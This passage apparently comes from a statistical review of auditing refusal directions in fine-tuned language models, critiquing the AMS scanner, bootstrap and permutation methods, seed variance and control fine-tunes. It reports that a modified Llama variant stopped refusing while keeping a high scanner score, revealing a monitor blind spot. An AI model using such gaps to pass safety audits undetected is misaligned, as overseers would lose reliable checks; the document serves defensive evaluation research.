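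The auditor should therefore bootstrap the corrected cosine, which splits the prompts into disjoint halves and multiplies only directions estimated from different halves. However, a resample contains several copies of some prompts, and a random split can put copies of one prompt in both halves, so that the halves share error again. On average, this restores exactly the noise that splitting was meant to remove, and the "corrected" cosine becomes the raw one. In the second row of the table, it would centre near 0.75 instead of 0.70. Keeping all copies of a prompt group in the same half prevents this.

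With that precaution, the standard deviation of the resampled values is a reasonable standard error when R is high. When noise dominates, the bootstrap errs on the safe side by overstating the uncertainty in the inner products, by a factor of about √3 in the limit of pure noise (derived here). As before, the auditor should leave values above 1 unchanged and treat the cosine as unresolved if more than about a tenth of the resamples give a negative squared length.

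An angle can't be negative, so its interval will almost always exclude zero, even if nothing moved. Mohapatra and Bassett avoid this by testing the difference between two angles, which can have either sign. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern of influence turned 14.2 degrees more than a second pattern did, with an interval from 3.5 to 48.2 degrees. This interval establishes that the difference is positive but leaves its size very uncertain.

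### A scanner that fits and scores on the same 16 pairs

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a tool that scans a model in 10 to 40 seconds for signs that someone has weakened its safety training. AMS covers three concepts (harmful content, resistance to prompt injection and refusal), with 16 matched pairs of prompts for each. In one pair, the prompts are how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse.

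For each concept, AMS computes a difference-in-means direction at every layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. It scores each layer by its separation, which is the gap between the two classes along that direction divided by their pooled standard deviation, and keeps the layer with the highest score. A model passes if its lowest score across the three concepts is above 3.5, and a score below 2.0 counts as no safety training detected.

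Because AMS fits the direction and measures the separation on the same 16 pairs, noise alone produces a positive score. Suppose the two classes have identical distributions with covariance matrix Σ, and an auditor draws n independent prompts from each:

1. The estimated direction is pure noise, with an expected squared length of 2 tr Σ/n.
2. The gap between the class means along their own difference equals the length of that difference, about √(2 tr Σ/n).
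3. The noise lies mostly where the activations vary most, so the variance within each class along it is about tr(Σ²)/tr Σ.
4. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

separation from noise alone ≈ √(2 × effective dimension / n)

With 16 prompts per class and an effective dimension of 50, sampling noise alone gives an expected score of 2.5, which would lift a model with no safety training out of the lowest band. With an effective dimension of 98, noise alone would be enough to pass. Noise also inflates the score when the separation is real. In a constructed example with 50 equally active dimensions and a true separation of 4, the expected score on the 16 prompts per class is √(16 + 6.25) = 4.7. On new prompts, the same direction would score 16/4.7 = 3.4, just below the pass mark.

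Messenger's results suggest that AMS has less noise than this. The two base models, which had no instruction training, scored only 0.69 and 0.48 for harmful content, probably because the prompts were matched. If the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.8, pairing multiplies the noise score by √0.2, and an effective dimension of 20 would give 0.71. Unless instruction-tuned models are much noisier, six of the seven scored too high (4.5 or more) for noise to be the explanation, so their scores must reflect a real difference between the classes.

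Choosing the layer with the highest estimated separation biases the result further upward. A typical interval in the study implies a standard error of about 0.86. If 13 layers had the same true separation and independent errors, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by 1.4 on average. Errors in neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual bias is smaller.

### What the scanner's intervals show

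Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times for each of 14 models and three concepts, which gave 42 intervals. Their median width was 3.36, nearly as large as the pass mark of 3.5. Of these intervals, 26 included the pass mark and 14 included the lower threshold of 2.0. A single scan therefore can't reliably classify many of these models.

For some models, the estimate lay outside its own interval:

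| Model | Harmful-content score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64 to 7.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 0.48 | 0.52 to 1.63 |

Messenger attributes the first result to an upward bias in the score and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval as the more honest summary. But both base models have estimates *below* their intervals, so for them the lower end is higher than the original score. Extra noise can raise or lower a score. It raises the score when there is little real separation, because refitting the direction to a noisier sample creates apparent separation. When the real separation is large, extra noise tilts the direction towards high-variance dimensions, which increases the spread and lowers the score.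 Under that explanation, the original score of 8.37 was high partly by chance.

The paper describes resampling "cached activation projections", which leaves it unclear whether each resample refitted the direction and chose the layer again. The intervals are not centred close to the estimates, as they would have been if the paper had resampled projections onto a fixed direction. This suggests that at least the direction was refitted. If the layer stayed fixed, the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing it.

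A better remedy is to separate fitting from scoring, as Messenger suggests for future versions. An auditor can choose the layer and direction on one half of the pairs, measure the separation on the other half, then swap the halves and average over many splits. Gangloff separates them one text at a time, recomputing a concept's direction without each text before scoring that text on the concept. With only 16 pairs, either approach will be noisy, and more pairs would help more than any resampling scheme.

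The pass mark has the same problem at the level of models, because Messenger set it using the 14 models that it then classified. Recalculating the thresholds with each model left out in turn gave 71% accuracy (10 of 14), and the pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55. An exact 95% interval for that accuracy is 42% to 92% (calculated here), which includes the 50% (7 of 14) that labelling every model as safe would have achieved. Even the 71% may be optimistic, because nine of the models belong to the Llama family. Leaving one out still leaves its relatives in the set, much as a random split leaves near-duplicate prompts on both sides.

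### A cosine threshold of 0.8 with 16 pairs

AMS can also compare a model with a trusted copy. The model fails if its direction has a cosine of 0.8 or less with the stored one, or if its separation has changed by 20% or more. An unmodified copy has a cosine of exactly 1.00, because AMS runs the same prompts through the same weights. That confirms the scan is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much a harmless fine-tune would lower the cosine.

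The shared-prompt formula gives some idea of what the threshold means. The table uses the reliabilities calculated earlier for 16 prompts per class, at per-dimension separations of 0.86 and 0.3, without adjusting for pairing.

| R | Error correlation q | Expected cosine if nothing moved | True rotation at which it reaches 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 39° |
| 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 32° |
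| 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 54° |
| 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Already below 0.8 |

Depending on the noise, the same threshold would accept a direction that had turned by 50 degrees or reject one that hadn't moved. An auditor can't tell which row applies without estimating R and q from the scanned models.

One of Messenger's results depends on which layers the threshold applies to. The model was an abliterated version of Gemma-2-9B, meaning that someone had modified it to stop it refusing. At the layer AMS selects for Gemma, the modified model's direction had a cosine of 0.83 with the original, and its separation had fallen 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01. Both values are within the limits, so the model should have been verified. Messenger counts it as a failure because the cosine fell below 0.8 at other layers, to as low as 0.70. The movement may well be real, but a rule that can fail a model at any of about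 30 layers should require a larger change than a rule that checks only one.

### Testing many layers at once

If each of 30 layers had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, an audit would flag at least one layer of an unchanged model 79% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 30 layers, this widens each 95% interval from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors on either side. Mohapatra and Bassett apply the correction across the four models in their comparison of angles.

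Bonferroni is wasteful for layers, because adjacent layers have nearly the same activations and make nearly the same errors. The bootstrap can account for this:

1. In each resample, compute the corrected cosine at every layer.
2. At each layer, express its distance from that layer's bootstrap average in standard errors.
3. Record the largest distance across all layers.
4. Take the value that 95% of these largest distances stay below, and use it at every layer in place of 1.96.

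The result will be close to 1.96 if the layers all vary together and will approach 3.14 if they vary independently. The auditor can then report the full curve across layers and draw conclusions from any part of it. Choosing one layer in advance, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, avoids the problem.

### Permutation tests that repeat the selection

A permutation test estimates how large a result would be if the labels carried no information. The auditor shuffles the labels, repeats the analysis and compares the original result with the shuffled ones. As with the bootstrap, each shuffled analysis must repeat every selection step. If the auditor chooses the best layer using the real labels and then shuffles only at that layer, the choice favors the real result over the shuffled ones.

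Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns*, show how large this advantage can be. They searched the neurons of video-processing models for a subspace that becomes active during events such as fights. They first selected the neurons that vary most in videos containing an event, then found the directions in which those neurons vary more than they do in ordinary videos. Without events, the ratio of the two variances should ideally be 1 in every direction. They shuffled the labels of whole videos rather than those of the short clips within them, and repeated the full procedure 20 times.

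For one model, the largest ratio with the real labels was 164.6, which was 22 times the largest from any shuffle (about 7.5), so the main finding easily survives this comparison. The largest shuffled ratios for the other two models were 8.3 and 8.8. These high ratios occurred even though the shuffled data had no real events to find. An analyst who instead compared the real data with the theoretical value of 1 would have accepted ratios of 5 or 6 as discoveries.

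AMS could use the same kind of test. Within each of the 16 pairs, the auditor would swap the harmful and harmless labels at random, refit the direction at all candidate layers and record the highest separation. There are 65,536 ways to swap the labels but only 32,768 distinct outcomes, because reversing every label gives the same score. This would measure the noise in each model directly instead of applying one threshold to every model. If several pairs come from the same template, their labels should be swapped together.

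Such a test shows only that the two classes differ, and a difference in vocabulary would be enough to produce that result. To test whether fine-tuning moved the direction, an auditor could repeatedly swap the two checkpoints' activations for a random half of the prompt groups, recompute both directions each time, and see how often their cosine is as low as the observed one. This tests whether the checkpoints are interchangeable, so it can also reject when the direction has become shorter or noisier without turning. To measure the rotation, the auditor still needs the corrected cosine and its interval.

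### Where the bootstrap fails for eigenvalues

Auditors who compare principal components may also want intervals for the eigenvalues, for instance to check that a spectral gap is real. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested such intervals in simulations with 1,000 samples. All the true eigenvalues were 1 except the largest, which they varied.

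The bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest sample eigenvalue by a factor of up to 60 when the data were normally distributed, with 500 dimensions and no distinct component. With 100 dimensions, the factor was still four. When the largest true eigenvalue was about 3.1, large enough to detect, the bootstrap variance was 2.2 times too large with 500 dimensions. The bootstrap's estimate of bias was too low in some settings and too high in others, so no simple adjustment would correct it. The bootstrap worked only when the largest eigenvalue was far above the rest.

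Repeated prompts explain part of the failure. Suppose 512 prompts have activations that are pure noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Each activation has a squared length of about 4,096, so a prompt that appears w times in a resample adds w × 4,096/512 = 8w to the variance along its own direction. In 512 draws, some prompt usually appears at least five times. The resample then has a component that is just that prompt's activation, with a variance of at least 40, while the largest eigenvalue in the full sample is about 14.7 (derived here).

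Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which helps. Yao and Lopes (2021), in *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA*, proved that the error of the bootstrap distribution for the leading eigenvalues is at most about

effective rank / √n

times a factor that grows slowly with n. The number of dimensions doesn't appear. They propose the ratio as a rough diagnostic, not as a literal error rate, because it contains an unspecified constant. For the power-law spectrum from the section on perturbation bounds, with an effective rank of 8.9 and 500 prompts, it is 0.40. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 7,900 prompts. For the spiked example with an effective rank of 373 and 512 prompts, it is 16, which offers no assurance at all.

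The theorem also requires clear gaps between the leading eigenvalues, each at least a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue. Yao and Lopes note that without such gaps the bootstrap can fail even in few dimensions, because eigenvalues don't change smoothly with the matrix where two of them coincide. In the power-law example, the gap after the tenth eigenvalue is less than 1% of the largest eigenvalue. An auditor can't use the bootstrap to confirm a gap that small, because the bootstrap is reliable only where the gap is already obvious.

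These results concern eigenvalues, but repeated prompts also distort the leading eigenvectors. A safer method for subspaces is to split the prompt groups into disjoint halves many times and report the principal angles between the two halves' subspaces in each checkpoint. No prompt then appears twice in a split, and the two halves share no error. As with split-half cosines, these angles overstate the error of the full sample, and their spread over repeated splits isn't a confidence interval.

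## Variation that more prompts do not remove

Splitting and resampling show how much a direction would change with other prompts from the same source, but not how much it would change with a different dataset, layer or training run.

### Precise directions that disagree

Joad and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in one unmodified model, Gemma-2-9B. They sorted prompts into four groups by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. Then they computed difference-in-means directions between pairs of groups at one layer and token position.

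| Contrast | What differs between the groups | Cosine between repeated estimates | Cosine with the first contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Harmfulness and refusal | 0.92 | – |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refusal, among harmful prompts | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | Refusal, among harmless prompts | 0.77 | 0.10 |

For the first contrast, they built a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones, then drew 100 samples of 32 prompts per class. The sample directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the reference, and none fell below 0.90. (Their summary table prints 0.92 for this comparison. The higher figure fits better, because it should equal √R, and 0.96² is the 0.92 in the first row.)

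The other contrasts give quite different directions. Dividing the cosine, 0.10, by √(0.92 × 0.77) to correct for sampling noise gives 0.12. Joad and colleagues got the same value by averaging the repeated estimates of each contrast before comparing them. So noise explains almost none of the disagreement, and the two directions are close to perpendicular.

Changing the dataset can change the direction even when the contrast stays the same. XSTest is a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Directions computed on XSTest for the first contrast had an average cosine of 0.70 with those from the large pool. Directions from different samples of 32 XSTest prompts per class had a cosine of 0.986 with one another, so if both datasets had the same true direction, the cosine between datasets should have been about √(0.92 × 0.986) = 0.95. Corrected for sampling noise,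 the cosine is 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, an angle of about 43 degrees (calculated here).

Two other datasets, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, label some prompts as safety violations. The directions computed from each dataset's violations had a cosine of 0.66, although both used the same pool of harmless prompts. An auditor who took the base model's direction from one dataset and the fine-tuned model's direction from the other could therefore report a large rotation even if the two models were identical.

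Differences in topic could explain the disagreement, but each of the 11 refusal categories in the study covers many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then steered the model with the new direction. One of the six rewritings clearly changed the style of the refusals, raising the number of answers of the intended kind from 6 to 26 out of 50. The others changed that number by 7 or fewer, so the cause of the disagreement is still partly unknown.

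Prompt wording can matter too. *VERS* (2026) computed a direction that makes a reasoning model express less doubt and finish sooner. Averaging the activations differently gave almost the same direction (cosine 0.999), but five paraphrases of the prompt template gave directions with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.754.

Auditors can address this variation by running several datasets through both checkpoints and reporting a corrected cosine for each. If the direction changes little on all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on which dataset the auditor chose.

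### Layer and token position

Cao and colleagues found that in models with weakened refusals, the base model's classifier kept a median of 38% of its separation at the template's last token. At the last token of the user's request, it kept between 97% and 113% in all 138 fine-tuned models. Two auditors who chose different positions would therefore disagree about whether fine-tuning had damaged the representation of harmfulness, even though both had measured correctly.

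The choice of layers also matters. At the template's last token, models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the base model, so an auditor who looked only at the first quarter of the layers would have missed the difference.

Choosing the layer by its result can also exaggerate similarity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction for refusing unanswerable questions with the direction for refusing unsafe ones. Using 213 sets of prompts matched in topic and format, it reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Each figure comes from the layer where the cosine was highest, so it is a maximum rather than a typical value. For Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports 0.71, while Joad and colleagues found 0.13 to 0.31 between their WildGuardMix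 safety direction and four kinds of non-safety refusal. The studies differ in prompts, layer and definition of refusal, and it is unclear from these figures which difference matters most.

An auditor has two defensible options. They can use separate prompts to fix the layer and position before looking at the comparison, then limit the conclusion to that site. Or they can report the whole range of results across sites, with the correction for testing many layers described earlier. Reporting the range also shows whether the conclusion depends on the site.

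### One fine-tuned checkpoint is a sample of one

The random seed of a training run typically sets the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices, so another seed gives a different model. Comparing one base checkpoint with one fine-tuned checkpoint therefore gives a single observation of what the training method does. Testing ten thousand prompts would describe that fine-tuned model very precisely, but it wouldn't show how much another run would differ.

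Let τ² be the variance between training runs and σ² the variance between prompts within a run. For m runs with n fresh prompts each, the average result has

variance = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

More runs shrink both terms, but more prompts shrink only the second. If every run uses the same prompts, the runs' sampling errors have some correlation q, and the second term becomes (σ²/n)(q + (1 − q)/m), which falls more slowly with more runs.

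In Cao and colleagues' results, three runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the same Alpaca data, with different seeds, complied with 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% of 288 harmful requests, a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points. If each request is an independent yes-or-no outcome, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves τ at about 11.9 points. The table, calculated for this report, applies the formula to these values and assumes fresh requests for each run.

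| Runs | Requests per run | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 288 | 12.3 points |
| 1 | 2,880 | 12.0 points |
| 2 | 144 | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 96 | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 288 | 7.1 points |

Two runs with 144 requests each give a better estimate than one run with 2,880 requests. The auditor couldn't have calculated the first row from only one run, because estimating τ requires at least two.

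This combination of model and data is unusually variable. Across the 40 combinations trained with LoRA, the median gap between the highest and lowest of three seeds was 5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 2.4 points at 20% compliance, so in a typical case more requests might help about as much as more runs.

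Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss also gave less harmful answers. On general user questions, the largest gap in harmfulness within such a pair was 19 points out of 100 with 24 questions, but only 4 points with 200. Most of the apparent difference between runs came from the small set of questions.

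For a fixed budget, the best number of prompts per run is

n = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a run / cost of a prompt)

This follows from minimising the variance for a given amount of compute. If a run takes as much compute as 1,000 prompts, the Llama figures give an optimum of about 130 prompts per run. With τ at 2 points and compliance near 20%, the optimum is about 630.

The same reasoning applies to directions. Let ω² be the expected squared length of the part specific to one run, relative to the squared length of the direction common to all runs. Two runs measured on separate prompts then have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + ω² + 2/(ns²)), where n is the number of prompts per class and s is the separation per dimension (derived here). For ω² = 0.11, more prompts cannot raise the expected cosine above about 0.90. At s = 0.86, going from 112 to 1,120 prompts per class raises it only from 0.88 to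 0.90. At s = 0.3, the same increase raises it from 0.76 to 0.89.

An interval for a claim about a method has to include variation between training runs as well as between test examples. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released repeated training runs of BERT, recommends a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together. Resampling is unreliable with few runs, though, and with three it understates the between-run variance of the average by a third. A conventional t interval for the three Llama runs is 47 ± 31 points, or 16% to 77% compliance (calculated here).

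### What is known about variation between seeds

Most published evidence concerns behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but every run was more harmful than the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some seeds gave cognitive-bias scores near zero while others gave much higher scores, and that averaging over three seeds recovered most of the pattern.

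Few studies report how a direction varies when researchers extract it again from runs that differ only in the seed. The nearest results answer slightly different questions:

- Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful advice. Independently trained versions shared a direction with an agreement of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for an empirical null. But they had learned from different data (medical, financial and sports advice), so the figure doesn't isolate the seed.
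- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier work also found similar misalignment directions across independently fine-tuned models.
- Cao and colleagues used three seeds throughout, but measured separation with the base model's classifier. In the three Llama runs above, it kept 27%, 29% and 28% of its separation at the template's last token.

In the Llama result, the separation hardly differed between seeds, while harmful compliance differed by 25 points, so the variance of one measurement may not be a good estimate of another's. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also repeated their experiment with three seeds, as the next section describes. Until more such measurements exist, an auditor who wants to make a claim about a method has to run several seeds and estimate ω² directly.

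### Control fine-tunes

Fine-tuning with several seeds can show that a change is repeatable, but not what caused it, because training on almost anything changes a model somewhat. A control fine-tune starts from the same checkpoint and matches the tested run in size and settings, but leaves out the factor being tested.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The control had correct answers to the same questions, and the same amount of training. With its reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 79% after the control and 62% after the harmful training. Compared with the unmodified model, the harmful advice seems to have cost 25 points. Compared with the control, it cost 16. (The test had only 35 requests, and Kaplan treats the control's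 own drop as within the noise.)

Kaplan also trained versions on data with intermediate shares of harmful answers. With reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers on a test of self-interest fell by 5, 15, 30 and 43 percentage points at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% harmful data. Each result comes from a separate training run, so the steady trend is harder to attribute to one unlucky run, although all the runs used the same seed.

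A control can also overturn a result. Nadaf trained on insecure code and, as a control, on the same code presented as teaching material. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers in 400 test generations. The rate was 1.8–5.2% after training on the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the control, so the increase does not show that the insecure-code data had a specifically harmful effect. A more sensitive measurement, based on the first training step, found a difference in the expected direction, but it was only about 7% as large as what the two datasets had in common.

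A good control uses the same prompts, number of training steps, learning rate and LoRA rank, and its answers match in number, length and format. This is easiest when the ingredient being tested is a property of the answers. Cao and colleagues' school mathematics data is a useful comparison for Alpaca, but it isn't a matched control because the two datasets differ in nearly everything.

For a direction, the auditor needs at least two seeds in each condition. The table gives constructed corrected cosines, already adjusted for prompt noise.

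| Checkpoints compared | Corrected cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Two control runs | 0.93 |
| Two runs with the ingredient | 0.92 |
| A control run and a run with the ingredient | 0.80 |
| Base and a control run | 0.88 |
| Base and a run with the ingredient | 0.75 |

Variation between runs lowers these cosines just as sampling noise does, so the auditor can correct for it by dividing again. The corrected cosine between the average control direction and the average direction with the ingredient is 0.80/√(0.93 × 0.92) = 0.86, an angle of 30 degrees. Between the base and the average control direction, it is 0.88/√0.93 = 0.91, or 24 degrees. Between the base and the average direction with the ingredient, it is 0.75/√0.92 = 0.78, or 39 degrees.

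Subtracting 24 from 39 would suggest that the ingredient turned the direction by 15 degrees, half the true figure. Rotations in many dimensions don't add up like distances along a line, so the auditor should compare the two conditions directly. The pairs should also have different seeds, because runs with the same seed may share part of their random variation.

When further training is impossible, a direction unrelated to safety can serve as the control. Cao and colleagues used request length. At the template's last token, their length classifier kept a median of 58% of its separation in models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Their harmfulness classifier kept 38% and 87%, respectively. So fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, but the loss of harmfulness information tracks the weakening of refusals much more closely than the loss of length information does.

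### Auditing a model and testing a method

Whether other training runs matter depends on the claim. Before a company releases a particular fine-tuned checkpoint, an auditor may need to know whether its refusal direction moved. Other seeds are irrelevant to that question because nobody will use those models. Uncertainty about prompts, datasets and layers still applies, but τ² does not. The auditor can say that the direction moved without claiming that the training data caused it.

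A claim that a dataset or training method moves the direction is about future runs. Cao and colleagues counted a model's refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. In three runs of Qwen3-14B on a set of coding instructions, compliance rose from 1.4% to 13.2%, 35.8% and 10.1%, so only the first two count as weakened. Each result would be a correct audit of that model, but none alone would describe the method. A developer who regularly retrains a model and releases each version under the same name needs evidence about both the individual version and the method.

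Running more seeds on one base model doesn't show whether a result holds for others. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs across seven chat models, which is good evidence about the dataset. But training on school mathematics left refusals intact in six of those models and weakened them by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B with all three seeds.

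## What a measured rotation says about safety behaviour

An auditor who has accounted for prompts, layers and training runs may be able to show that a refusal direction turned by 40 degrees, or hardly at all. Neither result shows whether the model now answers more harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied how rotation relates to behaviour by training the same models in several ways and measuring both the refusal direction and the behaviour each time.

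### Similar cosines, opposite behaviour

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. They compared four kinds of training:

- **Tasks only** uses no safety data.
- **Examples** adds 500 prompts with written answers. The 350 harmful prompts come with refusals and the 150 harmless ones with helpful answers.
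- **Matching** uses the same 500 prompts, but trains the model to reproduce the base model's output scores on them.
- **Both** combines the last two.

They computed each refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, at a layer and token position fixed for each model. The attack success rate is the share of 240 other harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, according to a separate judge model. For the last column, they ablated each checkpoint's own direction and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 held-out harmful prompts. All figures for the fine-tuned checkpoints are averages over three task orders.

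| Model and training | Cosine with base | Length relative to base | Attack success | Refusals removed by ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, base | 1 | 1 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 0.72 | 69.6% | −29% |
| Mistral, examples | 0.718 | 0.84 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, matching | 0.976 | 1.01 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 0.99 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama, base | 1 | 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
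| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 0.88 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, examples | 0.827 | 0.91 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, matching | 0.995 | 1.01 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.00 | 1.4% | 54% |

In Mistral, matching left the direction almost in place, with a cosine of 0.976, and the model still gave harmful answers to 46.7% of the requests. Training on examples turned the direction much further, to a cosine of 0.718, and harmful answers fell to 1.0%. Training on the tasks alone turned it about as far, to 0.737, but harmful answers rose to 69.6%.

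One reason is that the cosine measures distance from the base model, and the base Mistral model already answered half of the harmful requests. Preserving its direction went along with preserving that behaviour. But the cosine doesn't track the size of the behavioural change either. Combined training left the cosine at 0.960 and changed attack success by 45 points, while training on the tasks alone lowered the cosine to 0.737 and changed attack success by 17.5 points.

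Training on examples led to low attack success, but it also raised Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful from 13.0% to 66.4%. The rate after matching was 18.1%. An auditor who measured only harmful answers would have missed this increase.

### Whether sampling noise explains the mismatch

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give no sampling intervals for their cosines. They show how the cosines vary between task orders, but every order uses the same 112 prompts per class, so this variation leaves out most of the error from the choice of prompts. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and resemble unsafe ones, so the classes may be less well separated than in Varshney's measurements.

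The rough estimates calculated here use the limits for shared prompts and assume the same reliability R in both checkpoints. The cosines of 0.976 and 0.718 reflect different true cosines whenever R is above 0.742, which requires a separation per dimension of about 0.23. At a separation of 0.3, R is 0.83. At that reliability, matching turned Mistral's direction by at most 14 degrees, training on examples turned it by 30 to 49 degrees, and combined training turned it by at most 18 degrees. Yet combined training cut attack success from 52.1% to 7.1%. With 240 requests, the standard error of an attack success rate is at most about 3 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these results unless the classes are very poorly separated.

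### Refusals that survive ablation

Ablating Llama's own direction removed only 6% of its refusals after training on examples, but 71% after matching. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds and got 6% (standard deviation 1 point) and 69% (2 points). The difference in behaviour also held up, as attacks on Mistral succeeded an average of 1.1% of the time after training on examples and 45.4% after matching. Their tables for the three seeds don't include cosines, so it isn't clear how well the angles repeat.

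A smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, with one task order and one seed, showed the same contrast, 15% against 59%. The gap in Mistral was much narrower, 19% against 32%, and is much less certain, because with 60 prompts the standard error of that difference in a single run would be about 9 points (calculated here).

The measure can make a small change look large when the model refuses few prompts. After training on the tasks alone, Mistral refused only nine of the 60 prompts (15%), so its figure of −29% represents an increase of two or three refusals. Auditors should report the refusal rates before and after ablation as well as the ratio.

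Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't conclude that refusal in Llama became multidimensional, since a direction from another layer might have removed the refusals. They also relied on automated judges without checking them against human ratings, and they didn't test attacks that adapt to the model. They don't report the effect of ablating a comparison direction. This omission matters little for the 6%, but it means the 71% can't be attributed entirely to the refusal direction.

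### A scanner's score and harmful compliance

Messenger compared the AMS scanner's harmful-content score with behaviour by giving 20 harmful requests to each of the 14 scanned models. Models with a higher score tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was −0.423 and not significant (p = 0.13). The 95% interval for the first correlation, calculated here, runs from about −0.84 to −0.02.

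Most of that correlation comes from differences between kinds of model. Among the six ordinary instruction-tuned models that scored above the pass mark, the correlation is 0.04 (calculated here from the published scores). The score can help identify a model that never had safety training, but in this sample it doesn't predict which of two normally trained models will comply more often.

One of the 14 is a public variant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that no longer refuses. It complied fully with 19 of the 20 requests. Its score was 5.45, close to the original model's 5.67, and its separation stayed above 4 at every layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth. Even allowing for the scanner's wide intervals, this is good evidence that refusals can disappear while the separation stays large. Messenger describes the variant's direction as preserved too but gives no cosine, so the case doesn't show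 how far the direction rotated.

In Messenger's modified version of Gemma-2-9B, the cosine with the original direction was 0.83 at the selected layer, and compliance rose from 5% to 100%. Llama had almost the same cosine, 0.827, after training on refusal examples, but it refused nearly everything and had an attack success rate of 1.2%. The two studies used different models, prompts and layers, so the cosines aren't strictly comparable. Still, any single cut-off that flagged the Gemma model as unsafe would also have flagged the Llama model.

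### Where geometry and behaviour changed together

The idea that a moving refusal direction weakens safety has some support. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three language models during ordinary instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all three, mostly early in training. The paper's link between this drift and weaker safety is only a guess.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a closer connection between rotation and behaviour when it fine-tuned five models on harmful coding data. The probability that an answer would open with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and harmfulness directions turned by 54.4 degrees on average. With a defence during training, the probability was 0.34–0.77 and the average turn was 20.4 degrees. Both changes were smaller with the defence, but any defence that keeps a model closer to its starting point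 could reduce both without one causing the other. *Safety Direction Adapter* pooled 20 fine-tuned checkpoints and found only a weak association between the cosine and the loss of safety performance, and a cosine near 1 did not guarantee a small loss.

Cao and colleagues found a much stronger relation by measuring separation instead of angle. Across their 138 fine-tuned models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance kept less separation under the base model's classifier at the template's last token (rank correlation −0.87). The correlation ranged from −0.93 to −0.69 within individual base models. The requests a model complied with were also the ones that had moved furthest towards the harmless side. At the last token of the request, the correlation was only 0.16.

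All 138 models had trained on harmless data without added refusals, and the relation may not hold for other kinds of training. After training on refusal examples, Mistral's direction was 16% shorter than in the base model, although the model had become much less willing to give harmful answers. (Length is only one part of separation.)

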